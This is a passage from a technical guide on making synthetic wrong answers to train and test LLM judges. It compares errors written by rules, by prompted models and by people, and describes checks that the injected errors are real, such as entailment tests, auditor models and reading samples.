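Cao and Wang also used unedited summaries as negatives. They had noticed that models tend to assign a low probability to the first piece of an invented name or number, so they chose summaries with low-probability names or numbers. In one summary, a model gave the incorrect "Manchester City" a probability of 0.10 and the correct "Wayne" a probability of 0.92. The unedited summaries resemble natural errors more closely than any edit does, but a low probability only suggests that something is wrong. *CLIFF* used all of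 these negatives to train summarisation models to avoid errors, so it doesn't establish how well they would train a judge.

### Prompting a model to write an error

A current language model can follow written instructions, so one prompt can replace the parser, the swap rules and the gap-filling model. A prompted edit usually has five steps, shown here on the museum answer:

1. List the facts in the answer: the opening time, the closing time, the Monday closure and the price.
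2. Choose one that matters to the question, such as the closing time.
3. Choose an error type that suits it. A time is easy to alter, while the Monday closure is easier to remove.
4. Rewrite the answer with as little change as possible: "Visitors can come from ten to seven on any day except Monday, and a ticket is €12."
5. Return the edited answer with a record of the error's type (alteration), its place ("ten to seven") and an explanation (the reference gives 18:00).

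The developer can use the record to count the errors of each type in the data, compare the stated change with the actual one, and train the judge to locate and explain errors as well as flag them.

If the model chooses both the fact to edit and the type of error, it may keep making the same easy edit, such as changing a number. A developer can prevent this by fixing one of the two in advance.

#### FormalRx: one edit for every error type that applies

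*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used prompted edits to train a judge of translations of mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A compiler can confirm that the Lean version is well formed, but not that it means the same as the original. The judge therefore has to compare the two, with the original statement as the reference and the Lean version as the candidate answer.

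Wang and colleagues reviewed about 2,000 faulty translations by people and models and sorted the errors into 28 types. Some types concern the mathematics itself, such as confusing "for all" with "there exists". Others concern the conditions under which a statement holds, or the behaviour of Lean, which computes 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers. An error that fits two types is assigned to the one that ranks higher in a fixed order of priority.

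They started from 17,825 correct pairs. For each pair, Claude Sonnet 4 decided which of the 28 types could apply and wrote one damaged version for each of those. The prompt sets these conditions:

- The damaged statement must still compile.
- The model may change only what the error type requires, and must keep the names, order and style of everything else.
- The meaning must really change, so renaming a variable doesn't count.
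- The error should be one that a human translator could plausibly make.
- Edits to the same statement should differ in kind. Changing an upper limit of 100 to 99 and then to 101 counts as the same trick twice.
- If no suitable edit would compile, the model should reply that the type doesn't apply and explain why.

The last condition is especially useful. A model that must always produce an error will produce a far-fetched one when nothing natural fits.

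One of the seed statements is that, for every natural number k, the sum of 2^(k−j) × C(k+j, j) from j = 0 to j = k equals 4^k, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The edit changes only one short expression, replacing the range "0 to k" with a similar-looking command that stops at k − 1. The damaged statement still compiles, but it is false. For k = 1, the original sum is 2 + 2 = 4, but the damaged version has only the first term, so the equation becomes 2 = 4.

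The model wrote 70,832 damaged candidates, about four per pair. Of these, 56,673 compiled, and 52,521 also passed a second check in which the model classified the error again. Outdated Lean syntax and a quirk of the checking software caused much of the loss at compilation, so the compile rate is a poor measure of the quality of the errors.

No type of edit makes up more than 14% of the surviving candidates, although the rarest has only 58 examples. The most common is a missing premise, where the model deleted a condition the statement needs. Removals like this are missing from the radiology error list, and they are the edits judges most need training on.

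Even with a detailed prompt, the model often made unsuitable edits. In 240 judgements of the injection step, experts in Lean accepted only 78% of the edits as suitable errors of the intended type. They accepted 86% of the records after the second check, which also had to give the right place, reasoning and correction. A separate inspection of 200 examples found the right error type in 98%, but this was a less demanding test.

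*FormalRx* also includes a rare direct comparison of rules and prompts. Starting from the same 17,825 pairs, Wang and colleagues applied six rules from earlier work, including changing a constant, changing an exponent, negating an equation and pairing a statement with the wrong translation. They then trained a judge on the result and tested it on 7,030 held-out examples:

| Training errors written by | Error recall | Precision of flags | False-alarm rate (calculated) |
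| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 5% | 97% | under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 93% | 18% |

The judge trained on rule-written errors accepted almost everything. It had learned to detect the changes the rules make and missed errors such as a misused "and" or a missing condition. The size of the gap between the two judges is misleading, however, because the second judge was trained on errors from the same prompted model that wrote the test errors. A test set of rule-written errors might have favoured the first judge. FactCC was also trained on rule-written errors and detected natural errors fairly well, probably because its rules copied the mistakes that summarisation models were making at the time. These results suggest that rules train a judge to detect the kinds of error they cover and very little else.

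#### Minimal changes to answers about images

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, prompted a model to damage answers about images. They fixed the error type and left the place to the model. Each of their three prompts leaves the final answer correct and damages only the reasoning:

- The first asks for a small misreading of the image.
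- The second asks for a subtle flaw in the logic.
- The third asks for one or two accidental-looking slips, such as a misspelling, a swapped pair of digits (12010 becomes 10210) or a missing half-sentence, with 95% of the text unchanged.

All three ask for changes that a person would hardly notice. The model must return the damaged response and an explanation separately, and must not reveal in the response that the error is deliberate. Otherwise, the model might add a note about its mistake, and the judge could learn to look for the note.

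The published examples show how hard it is to make only one small change. One answer uses a family tree to work out how a disease is inherited. The model changed an affected daughter to a son in the opening observations, but the later analysis still refers to the same person as female. A judge could therefore catch this tiny edit without looking at the image. In another example, about a cell structure, the model was supposed to introduce one small logical flaw, but it changed three bullet points and the sentence after them, adding vague qualifications and giving chloroplasts an extra membrane.

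Chen and colleagues used these prompts to write 738 test pairs, not to train their judge. Most large models detected the injected errors easily. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the undamaged version in 92% to 99% of the pairs, depending on the error type. When both answers were unedited model outputs of similar length, it picked the correct one in only 70% to 87% of pairs. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the injected errors were in answers to fairly easy questions. Still, telling a model to make an error hard for people to notice doesn't guarantee that the error will be hard for a judge to detect, especially when the judge can compare the edited answer with the original.

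The labels also depend on the grading rule, since a judge that grades only the final answer should accept all 738 damaged responses.

### Graded damage

The edits described so far produce an answer that is either right or wrong. Some projects write several versions of the same answer, each worse than the last, to test whether a judge's score falls as errors accumulate.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, built such a pipeline at EURECOM, a French research institute. It writes five versions of each trusted answer, from A0, which is correct, to A4, which is mostly wrong:

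1. A language model paraphrases the trusted answer to produce A0.
2. A grammar parser marks the phrases that carry facts, such as dates, quantities and places. It skips the subject of each sentence, because changing "Maria left the room" to "Bob left the room" alters too much at once.
3. The program drops any phrase that shares an important word with the question.
4. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the program keeps the top share, for example 80%.
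5. The program divides these phrases into four groups, each with a mix of more and less important facts.
6. A language model replaces the first group with plausible falsehoods to produce A1. It then replaces the second group in A1 to produce A2, and continues in the same way to A4.

The prompt for the last step asks the model to list two or three alternatives for each phrase before choosing one. A replacement must be of the same kind as the original, so a country replaces a country and a gas replaces a gas. Double brackets mark the phrases the model must not change.

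Each version contains all the errors of the one before, so the order is reliable unless an edit is harmless. In an answer about American independence, A1 moves the declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776. A2 changes the year to 1781, A3 turns the federal holiday into an "unofficial event", and A4 replaces British rule with Spanish rule.

These levels can't be used directly as labels for training a judge, because whether an answer counts as wrong depends on the grading rule. The question in this example asks which country the United States won its independence from, and A1, A2 and A3 all still answer "Britain".

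Another example question is who breaks a tie in the US Senate. All five versions correctly answer that the vice president does, including the one with "severe" damage, because the edits only affect details such as legal citations and dates. This is predictable, since steps 2 and 3 both protect the words most closely connected to the question, and the vice president is the subject of the sentence.

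Protecting subjects can also cause contradictions. In an answer about the song "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", the pipeline changes the composer from Stephen Foster to Henry Bishop, but the next sentence still begins with Foster composing it. Gharsallah and colleagues accept that such an edit should count as a failure.

Gharsallah and colleagues also compared the pipeline with experts doing the same job by hand. Two evaluators looked at 100 pairs of answers, covering five levels for each of 20 questions, without knowing which version came from the pipeline and which from an expert. They chose the version that better matched the intended level, or accepted or rejected both. The versions tied in 85% of the pairs, and in 82.5% when the error-free A0 answers were excluded.

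This is weaker evidence that the two are interchangeable than it sounds, because the definition of a tie is loose. It includes pairs in which one evaluator had a preference and the other had none, which happened in 35 of the 80 pairs with errors. Both evaluators rated both versions as good in only 32. Their agreement was 0.11, barely above chance. When they agreed on a winner, they chose the pipeline six times and the expert three times. The pipeline is evidently not much worse than an expert at producing a given level of damage. But the study did not ask the evaluators whether the pipeline's errors resemble the ones models make naturally, and that resemblance matters more for training a judge.

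Gharsallah and colleagues then used 500 graded answers to test judges. Six open-weight models scored each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the reference. The rank correlation between damage level and score ranged from −0.70 to −0.86, where −1 would mean the score always fell as the damage increased. Methods that split the answer into claims and checked each one did better, at −0.94 to −0.96.

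*LLM as a Meta-Judge* uses six levels, from 0 for a paraphrase to 5 for severe hallucination. The model writes each version from the trusted answer and a description of the level, not from the previous version, so the order of severity depends on how well it follows the descriptions. More levels would make the order harder to maintain, because neighbouring descriptions would overlap.

The damage levels are meant to replace human ratings when a developer is choosing an evaluation metric. To test this, *LLM as a Meta-Judge* ranks metrics by how closely they follow the damage levels, then by how closely they follow human ratings, and correlates the two rankings. The correlation was above 0.9 in several set-ups for questions in Czech and Slovak. It was between 0.27 and 0.51 for translation from English into Icelandic, and between 0.04 and 0.83 for summaries, depending largely on which model had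 written the damaged text. A high correlation means that the levels are good enough on average to compare metrics, but the levels of individual answers may still be wrong, which matters for training a judge because it learns from individual labels.

### Errors written by people

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) is the largest effort here to write errors by hand. It contains 889 pairs of news summaries, each with an original and a copy containing one deliberate error. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote the errors and had to change as little as possible. In one pair, the only change is from "homegrown" to "foreign" in a description of a football club's players.

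For the first 693 pairs, Ma and colleagues told the writer which of seven error types to produce. Six of the types are errors about what happened, who or what was involved, or when or where it happened. For each of these three subjects, one type misuses information from the article and another adds information that isn't in it. The seventh type is a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing.

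People didn't always follow these instructions. Ma and colleagues checked every edit by hand and found that 16% had a different type of error from the one requested. One writer had to introduce an error of time or place but changed the value of a drug seizure from $105 million to $250 million. Another had to use a word from outside the article but picked "pummeled", which the article contains. The summaries still disagree with the article, so these mistakes wouldn't affect a judge that learns only "correct" or "incorrect".

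For the other 196 pairs, the writers could make any error they liked. Only five of their edits didn't fit the seven types, so the list is fairly complete. But the mix was different, with only one pronoun error and about 63% of edits bringing in information from outside the article. People favour some errors when they can choose, so a developer who wants an even mix has to assign the types.

In *BUMP*, Ma and colleagues object mainly to test sets that consist of ordinary machine-written summaries. These summaries differ in length and content and may contain several errors at once, so if a metric gives one a low score, nobody can tell which error caused it. A minimal pair solves this problem, whoever writes it. Ma and colleagues also wanted to know whether metrics could catch errors in human writing, which machine-written summaries can't reveal. They wrote before prompted error injection became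 common, so their objection doesn't apply directly to a model that has to make one precise change. They are sometimes credited with a more general distrust of errors written by models. Gharsallah and colleagues, for example, explain the choice of human writers by saying that model errors differ systematically from human ones.

*BUMP* found that human-written errors differed from those made by models. Automatic metrics scored 50% to 70% at separating good summaries from bad ones on *BUMP*, where 50% is chance, and 70% to 84% on existing collections of machine-written summaries. Summarisation models also gave the human-edited summaries a lower probability, meaning that they were less likely to write such text.

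Harder errors are useful for testing how careful a judge is. For training, however, it is a concern that these edits are, by this measure, further from what models write, because a judge of model answers needs to recognise what models get wrong.

Ranking minimal pairs correctly isn't enough for pointwise judging, which needs a threshold that works for every answer. The metrics that most reliably scored a damaged summary below its original tended to be poor at separating good summaries from bad ones across the whole collection. A judge may score the version with "foreign" below the version with "homegrown", yet score both above a perfectly accurate summary of another article.

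A human writer who adds errors to a text may start from one that already has some. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original summaries disagreed with their articles before editing. The edited copy is still worse than the original, so the pair can be used to train a pairwise judge. But a pointwise judge would be trained on a flawed original wrongly labelled as correct.

### Choosing between them

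Realistic mistakes and correct labels matter more than scale, although scale is the most obvious difference between using rules, language models and people to write the edits.

| | Rules | Prompted model | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published example | FactCC: about 1 million examples | FormalRx: 70,832 candidates, 52,521 kept | BUMP: 889 pairs |
| Cost of another example | Almost nothing | At least one model call, plus checks | A person's time, plus checks |
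| Variety | Only errors that someone wrote a rule for | Any error that a prompt can describe | Wide, but skewed towards favourite errors |
| Subtlety | Low when the program ignores meaning | Fluent, but sometimes contradicts the rest of the answer | High enough to defeat many metrics of 2022 |
| Main risk to the label | The swapped text may still be true | The model may miss the intended error or add others | The original may already contain an error |

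For most training sets, a prompted language model is the sensible default. It can write tens of thousands of removals and changes of logic that are hard to express as rules. The expert ratings in *FormalRx* show why the model's output needs to be checked before use.

Rules remain useful for times, prices and quantities. A program can replace 18:00 with 19:00 and guarantee the one-hour difference, whereas a model may choose a value too close to the original or miss a second mention. The two can also be combined, with a program choosing the new value and listing every place the old one appears, and a model then fitting the new value into the sentences. This would have prevented the contradiction about Stephen Foster, because the pipeline would have changed either every mention of his name or none.

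Another option is to edit the source document instead of the answer. The training data for MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, includes documents edited to remove the support for a claim, while the claim itself stays the same. This avoids the tell-tale wording that an edited answer can have.

Human writers make the most sense where the errors require expertise or where a few hundred examples are enough. OpenAI's contractors, for instance, inserted subtle bugs into code by hand. Human writers are also a good choice for a small test set, since a wrong label there distorts every later comparison. They should work from a list of errors that models have actually made, because the errors people chose freely in *BUMP* suggest that they would otherwise write rather different ones.

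## Checking that an injected error is a real error

Every method of writing errors produces some edits that don't deserve the label "incorrect". Other edits do make the answer wrong, but not in the way the developer recorded. An edit to the museum answer can fail in at least six ways:

| Failure | Example | Is the answer wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changed | The model returns the original answer | No |
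| The removed fact is still there | The edit deletes the Monday closure, but a later sentence says "open Tuesday to Sunday" | No |
| The new value means the same or is also true | "€12" becomes "twelve euros" | No |
| The reference supports the added claim | "The museum is open six days a week" | No |
| A second error slipped in | The edit changes the closing time as intended, but also the price | Yes, but the record is incomplete |
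| The text was cut short | "Visitors can come from" | Usually, but not because of the intended error |

A correct answer labelled "incorrect" teaches the judge to raise false alarms. An unrecorded second error matters less if the judge only gives verdicts, but it misleads a judge that has to locate or explain errors. If the altered answers are cut off mid-sentence, the judge can learn to reject answers for that reason instead of checking their facts.

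An edit can fail to make a sentence false in a way that is easy to overlook. *AMRFact* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates one type of error with a sentence about two tennis players teaming up at Wimbledon. The edit replaces the tournament with "this year's All England Club". That club hosts Wimbledon, so the new sentence is clumsy but arguably true.

### A false gap between two languages

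*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how cut-off text produced a convincing but false result. The study was meant to measure the biases of LLM judges in Turkish and English. For each Turkish item, a model read the start of a Wikipedia article and wrote one faithful answer and one wrong answer. The English pairs came from HaluEval, an existing collection. Three judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2, then had to pick the faithful answer in each pair.

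GLM was right on 96% of the English pairs but only 64% of the Turkish pairs written by DeepSeek, a gap of 32 points. The gap then held up under the usual checks:

- **Replication.** A pilot with 50 items had already shown low accuracy in Turkish, at 54%. With 500 items the estimate was 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 68%.
- **A plausible cause.** GLM's technical reports describe training data dominated by Chinese and English, and the other two judges' scores matched their general ability in Turkish.
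- **A controlled experiment.** GLM scored 61% on a set of 200 pairs written by DeepSeek and 100% when Gemini wrote the pairs. Ballı concluded that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's writing in particular.

The lengths of the wrong answers were also a warning sign, since DeepSeek's averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. Ballı noticed the difference but took it as consistent with the theory, reasoning that very short answers would be hardest for the judge with the weakest Turkish.

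Ballı found the fault only by reading about twenty raw items, none of which contained a proper wrong answer. In the full count, 81% of DeepSeek's intended wrong answers began with a polite opening such as "Tabii ki" ("Of course") and broke off. Another 12.2% repeated the faithful answer word for word, and the remaining 6.8% were other fragments.

The program used the same function to write answers and to judge them, and that function limited output to five tokens (word fragments). That is enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but not for a model to write an answer. Gemini's answers came through separate code without this limit, so only DeepSeek's pairs seemed difficult.

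Ballı raised the generation limit to 300 tokens and told the model to leave out pleasantries. The share of valid wrong answers rose from 0% to 98.8%, and GLM's accuracy on DeepSeek's pairs rose to 100%. This second test had only 80 pairs, but that is enough to rule out a 32-point gap.

The fault also distorted the measurement of a real bias. Given the same answer with and without a bullet point, DeepSeek chose the bulleted version for 43% of Turkish answers of one or two words and 81% of those with at least 16 words. From the short answers alone, Ballı would have concluded that DeepSeek slightly preferred plain text.

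Ballı used these pairs to test judges. A judge trained on them would have learned to flag fragments, and about one pair in eight would have had the same text under both labels.

### Why rule-based edits are easier to check

In software engineering, a test oracle is a way to decide whether a program's output is correct. Ballı argues that rule-based edits come with an oracle that is easy to run. If a rule replaces the first number in a sentence, a program can apply the rule to the original again and compare the result with the stored negative. A program can't check a model-written negative this way, because there is no rule to rerun. A cut-off answer can also look just like a short but complete one, so someone has to read it.

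Ballı took 50 Turkish sentences containing numbers and wrote a program to change the first number in each. The program deliberately skipped some edits at random, which left 20 sentences unchanged. A plain string comparison between each original and its negative correctly identified all 20 skipped edits and all 30 real ones, without model calls or human reading.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a skipped edit leaves the text identical and a string comparison will always find it. Most of DeepSeek's fragments differed from the faithful answers, so they were harder to detect. But the same comparison would have caught the 12.2% that were exact copies, and that should have prompted a look at the data. Many model providers also report when a reply has hit its token limit. Quick checks can therefore find gross faults in model-written negatives, but there is no quick way to confirm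 that the remaining text contains the intended error.

Rules often fail to find anything to change. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, used three rules to damage the passages that a question-answering model had retrieved, and logged how many passages each rule really altered. The table shows how often a rule made every edit requested:

| Rule | One passage requested | Two requested | Three requested |
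| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap a name or place | 52% | 40% | 29% |
| Swap a number | 41% | 18% | 6% |
| Insert a negation | 57% | 44% | 37% |

The number rule did worst because most of the passages had no number it could change. In 418 of the 1,323 runs (32%), the program made no edit. A developer who labelled passages by the edit requested would have marked the clean passages in those runs as damaged.

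Among questions that the model answered correctly from clean passages, it went wrong 0.4% of the time when the program had made no edit and 72% of the time when the program had altered all three passages. An earlier version of the study had the opposite problem, because a rounding formula damaged one passage even in the baseline that was meant to be clean. That version also ranked the rules by how often they misled the model, but Fasolino has withdrawn the ranking, partly because some rules had damaged the passages more than others.

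Logging the edit or comparing the text before and after shows whether the wording changed, but not whether the meaning did. For example, "18:00" and "6 pm" are different strings for the same time. A comparison also doesn't show whether a new value happens to be true, whether a removed fact still appears in another sentence, or whether the edit introduced a second error.

Testing software by planting bugs in it raises the same difficulty, because the changed code can behave exactly as before. No program can recognise every such case. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that a model asked to identify these harmless changes found only 47% of them, and that 79% of the changes it called harmless were. Many should have been easy to identify, since 61% of the harmless changes consisted of a single misleading comment.

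### Checks in order of cost

A string comparison takes almost no time, so it makes sense to run it on every edit. The next fastest check is the ratio of the edited answer's length to the original's. The museum answer has 17 words. Altering the closing time leaves the ratio at 1, removing the Monday closure lowers it to 0.71, and adding "Parking is free" raises it to 1.18. A two-word fragment has a ratio of 0.12. The acceptable range depends on the edit, since a removal should shorten the answer and an addition should lengthen it.

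#### Entailment tests

An entailment test, which estimates whether one text follows from another, needs to run in both directions:

| Edit | Does the edited answer follow from the original? | Does the original follow from the edited answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless rewording | Yes | Yes |
| Removal | Yes | No |
| Alteration | No | No |
| Added contradiction or unsupported claim | No | Yes |

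An edit is harmless only if the answer to both questions is yes. This test catches edits that merely swap in a synonym or remove a fact stated elsewhere in the answer. The developer also has to check added claims against the reference or source document, because a claim may be supported there even if the original answer left it out.

Published filters often run only one test, which is a problem for removals. Qiu and colleagues discard an edited summary if it follows from the original with a score above 0.9. This is reasonable for their task, because a summary can leave things out and still be accurate. The same filter would discard nearly every removal in the museum answers.

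*CECOR* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer chain of filters on data for training a model to correct false claims. An edited claim must have an acceptable length, differ from the original, read fluently, require at least two steps of reasoning and contradict the evidence. The last condition would exclude unsupported additions as well as removals.

Filtering can still help a lot. Qiu and colleagues applied their entailment test to three sets of training data, along with a second test that removes summaries that have drifted too far from the article. They trained the same kind of classifier on each set before and after filtering:

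| Training data | Examples before | Examples after | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactCC | 1,003,355 | 81,270 | 57.4% | 65.8% |
| FalseSum, written by filling in hidden phrases | 287,884 | 25,258 | 52.6% | 56.0% |
| AMRFact, written by editing a graph of the sentence's meaning | 283,140 | 13,834 | 61.1% | 68.2% |

The test summaries came from newer models than those in FactCC's original test, which probably explains much of its lower score here. All three classifiers improved after filtering removed more than 90% of their training data. Some of the improvement may come from removing off-topic text instead of wrong labels, and Qiu and colleagues chose the cut-offs using a separate part of the same benchmark. The results therefore show that a million unchecked examples can be worse for training than 80,000 filtered ones, but not how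 much wrong labels alone lower performance.

#### A model as auditor

A larger model can check things an entailment test can't, such as whether the edit is of the intended type. The simplest option is to ask the model that wrote the error to check it.

A model that misunderstands an error type when writing may misunderstand it again when checking. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert 11 types of error into correct outputs and then check its own work. It passed 82.3% of the edits. Two of the researchers reviewed 1,240 examples from the resulting data against the same written criteria, and only 66% passed. Many of the rejected examples were probably still incorrect answers, because the criteria also required the right type of error, in the right place, with no other errors. But GPT-4o's approval was a poor guide to whether an edit matched its record. Xu and colleagues repaired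 or dropped the failures in their test set, while the roughly 90,000 training examples had only the automatic check.

When a model checks an injected error, asking it for something the developer can verify is safer than asking for a verdict. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, had GPT-4o insert errors into Chinese financial documents and then recheck them in context. For calculation errors, they asked it for the formula instead of an opinion on whether the error was valid. Five experts then reviewed the edits that passed and removed those that had caused unintended errors elsewhere in the document.

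An independent auditor, preferably from another developer, is less likely to share the writer's mistakes. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation* uses a second model to compare answers in both orders. *Dual Optimal* (2026), which builds pairs of good and deliberately worse replies, used GLM-5-Turbo only to audit pairs that had already passed its filters. GLM still rated 8.8% of the worse replies as too weak a contrast. A graduate student found fewer problems, and *Dual Optimal* treats the student's figures as more reliable. But people also miss errors, so the lower count is not necessarily more accurate.

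#### The five gates of the Eval-Pair Matrix

The most explicit set of checks is in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, which plants a false claim in source passages and has models answer questions from them. A language model and an automatic search for leaked values check each edit against five conditions:

1. **Type validity:** the new value is the same kind of thing as the old one, and the grammar still works.
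2. **Answer causality:** a faithful answer to the question would change.
3. **Global consistency:** every rewritten passage supports the new claim, and none still supports the old one.
4. **No leakage:** the original value is gone, along with any details that would reveal it.
5. **Contradiction:** the original passages contradict the new claim.

In the museum example, changing the year the museum was founded would fail answer causality, because nobody asked about it. Changing one of two mentions of the closing time would fail global consistency.

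Of the 300 edits in the final pool, 275 met all five conditions. One of the failed edits concerned the benefits and risks of the cryptocurrency Ethereum for long-term investors. It replaced two with 17 as the number of past upgrades, out of 19, that had noticeably moved the price. The edit failed on type validity, answer causality and leakage.

An edit that passes can still leave clues. One edit changed a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35% but kept the season's total attendance, so anyone who knew the previous year's total could work out the real increase.

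The answers still need their own labels, because a model may not repeat the planted claim. Only 437 of 897 answers simply adopted it. The others gave the original value, mentioned both, refused to answer or avoided the subject. An answer that avoids the planted claim can still be wrong. A human reviewer checked 25 answers that were labelled as free of the planted claim but that a judge had flagged. The judge had found a different, real error in 22 of them, and none was a clear false alarm. Developers therefore need to check the answers they label "correct" as well as the ones they damage.

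#### Human reading

Human review is the most expensive way to check injected errors, but it can cover everything at once. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) plants errors in the reports and working steps of AI research agents. After automatic filters removed unchanged and malformed examples, two annotators checked that the edited version had the intended error, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other major failures. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.86.

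Reading a small sample is enough to find a widespread fault like the five-token limit. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items for every combination of model, language and prompt before calculating any statistics. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number needed for a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item is ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p). That is 13 items at a 30% fault rate, 44 at 10% and 459 at 1%. Twenty items are too few to rule out a less common problem. If 8% of edits are harmless, a sample of 20 will contain no harmless edits about 19% of the time.

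### How many bad labels remain

Suppose a developer has 10,000 edits, of which 8% are harmless. A check removes 90% of the harmless edits but also wrongly rejects 5% of the real errors:

| | Harmless edits | Real errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the check | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 720 | 460 | 1,180 |
| Kept | 80 | 8,740 | 8,820 |

The share of bad labels falls from 8% to about 0.9% (80 of 8,820). If a check found only 47% of the harmless edits, as the one for planted software bugs did, and rejected the same number of real errors, it would leave 424 bad labels, or 4.6%.

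Of the 1,180 edits that the check rejected, 460 are real errors. Reusing all the rejected edits as examples of harmless changes, labelled "correct", would mislabel 39% of them and teach the judge to accept the kinds of error that the check missed.

### The subtle errors that a model discards

The 5% of real errors that a model rejects tend to be the ones it can't detect. Suppose 1,200 of the 9,200 real errors are subtle, and the check rejects 380 of those along with 80 of the obvious ones. The overall rejection rate is still 5%, and the share of bad labels is still 0.9%. But the check has removed nearly a third of the subtle errors, and their share of the real errors has fallen from 13% to 9%.

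Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, recognise this problem in their own data for training a hallucination detector. They keep an example only if a strong model's verdict matches the existing label, and warn that this can leave too many easy examples. They therefore group the examples by meaning and pick a central one from each group. A new example stays in the training set only if showing it to the model makes the correct outputs more likely for at least half of these central examples. This protects variety, but it can't restore examples that were dropped because the strong model missed a subtle error.

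In programming, *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) similarly found that relying strictly on model-written tests skewed the training data towards simpler problems and discarded useful solutions. Checking was still useful, since models trained on correct solutions beat those trained on incorrect ones by 3 percentage points.

An auditor that has to find the error unaided could discard many valid errors. When 14 judges scored the human-checked reports in *Time to REFLECT*, the best judge gave the damaged version a lower score than the original in only 47.5% of pairs. A filter that kept only the errors this judge noticed would have discarded more than half of a valid set. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still be most likely to discard the errors they find hardest to detect. Removals are especially at risk because judges are poor at noticing missing content.

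Auditing is much easier when the auditor sees the original answer, the edited answer and the record of the edit. The auditor then only has to decide whether the stated change alters the meaning, instead of searching for an error. The judge being trained should never be the auditor, because the surviving examples would mostly be errors it can already catch.

Developers can also use the auditor's confidence to decide which objections to trust. *FINER* (2026), a benchmark of questions about false details in images, has people inspect cases where a model's answer disagrees with the label, ten at a time, to find the confidence level below which the details really are false. Another model rewrites the details that drew more confident objections, and the other details stay in as hard but valid examples. Ten is a small sample, though, and if a quarter of the remaining details were true, a sample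 of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time.

A developer building a training set of museum answers would benefit from recording the rejection rate for each type of edit and having people read a sample of the rejected edits. If most of the rejected removals do leave out a required fact, the developer should put them back and loosen the check for removals.

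## Building the training set and training the judge

Checked injected errors are only part of a training set. The developer also needs correct answers to go with them, a decision about what the judge should write, and natural answers for testing. A sound procedure has seven steps:

1. Split the questions into training, validation and test parts before editing anything. All answers to the same question go in the same part.
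2. Inject errors into the training part only. The other two parts keep natural answers, with labels from people.
3. Run the label check and drop the edits that fail.
4. Add correct answers, both unedited originals and harmless edits of them.
5. Mix right and wrong answers in chosen proportions and shuffle them.
6. Fine-tune the judge on the mixture.
7. Use the validation part to choose the threshold at which the judge flags an answer, then measure the judge on the test part.

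The split into training and test sets comes first because an edited answer is nearly a copy of its original. Suppose each question has one correct answer and three damaged versions, and a developer randomly assigns 80% of all these answers to the training set. The chance that a test answer has no other version in the training set is then 0.2³, or 0.8%. A judge that has memorised the museum's real closing time can flag "ten to seven" without using the reference, so its test score will overstate its performance on new questions. If several questions draw on the same source document, splitting by document is safer.

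The threshold in step 7 applies to the probability that the judge assigns to "incorrect". A developer could choose the lowest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate on natural validation answers below, say, 5%, rather than use the default of 0.5. The default may fit poorly because the training mixture rarely has the same share of wrong answers as real use, and injected errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. The validation part needs enough wrong answers to measure error recall precisely. With only 40, a recall of 75% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

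Judges that write an explanation first are harder to adjust, because the probability of the verdict after the explanation tends to be close to 0 or 1. Sampling several explanations and counting how many end in "incorrect" gives a more useful score.

### A harmless edit for every injected error

If a developer leaves every correct answer unchanged and has a language model rewrite only the wrong ones, that model's typical wording and punctuation will appear only in answers labelled "incorrect". The judge can then do well in training by detecting this style and ignoring the facts. In use, it would flag correct answers written in that style and accept wrong answers written in another.

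The remedy is to have the same model rewrite correct answers too, with a prompt as similar as possible, and keep their label at "correct". Each harmless edit should copy the side effects of one type of injected error:

| Injected error | Matched harmless edit | What the judge might learn without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Visitors can come from ten to six, and a ticket is €12." | "Open from ten to six daily except Monday, and tickets are €12." | Short answers are wrong |
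| "from ten to seven" | "from ten until six" | Answers in the editing model's wording are wrong |
| "The museum closes at 19:00." (added) | "The museum closes at 18:00." (added) | Answers that give the closing time twice are wrong |
| "Parking is free." (added) | "Entry isn't free." (added) | Answers with an extra sentence are wrong |

The shortened correct answer has 12 words, the same as the version without the Monday closure, so the judge can't use length to tell them apart. "Entry isn't free" adds a sentence but no new information, because the reference already gives a price. Reordering the facts also helps. Without it, the judge could learn to treat the last fact as wrong if the editing model tends to put the changed fact there.

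*LLM as a Meta-Judge* requires the model to keep every version of a summary, including the harmless paraphrase, within 10% of the reference's word count. Such a limit suits alterations better than removals, which shorten an answer.

Edits meant to be harmless need their own label check. If a paraphrase turns "any day except Monday" into "any weekday except Monday", it omits the weekend opening and should no longer be labelled "correct". The two-way entailment test can catch this.

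#### Crome's neutral pairs

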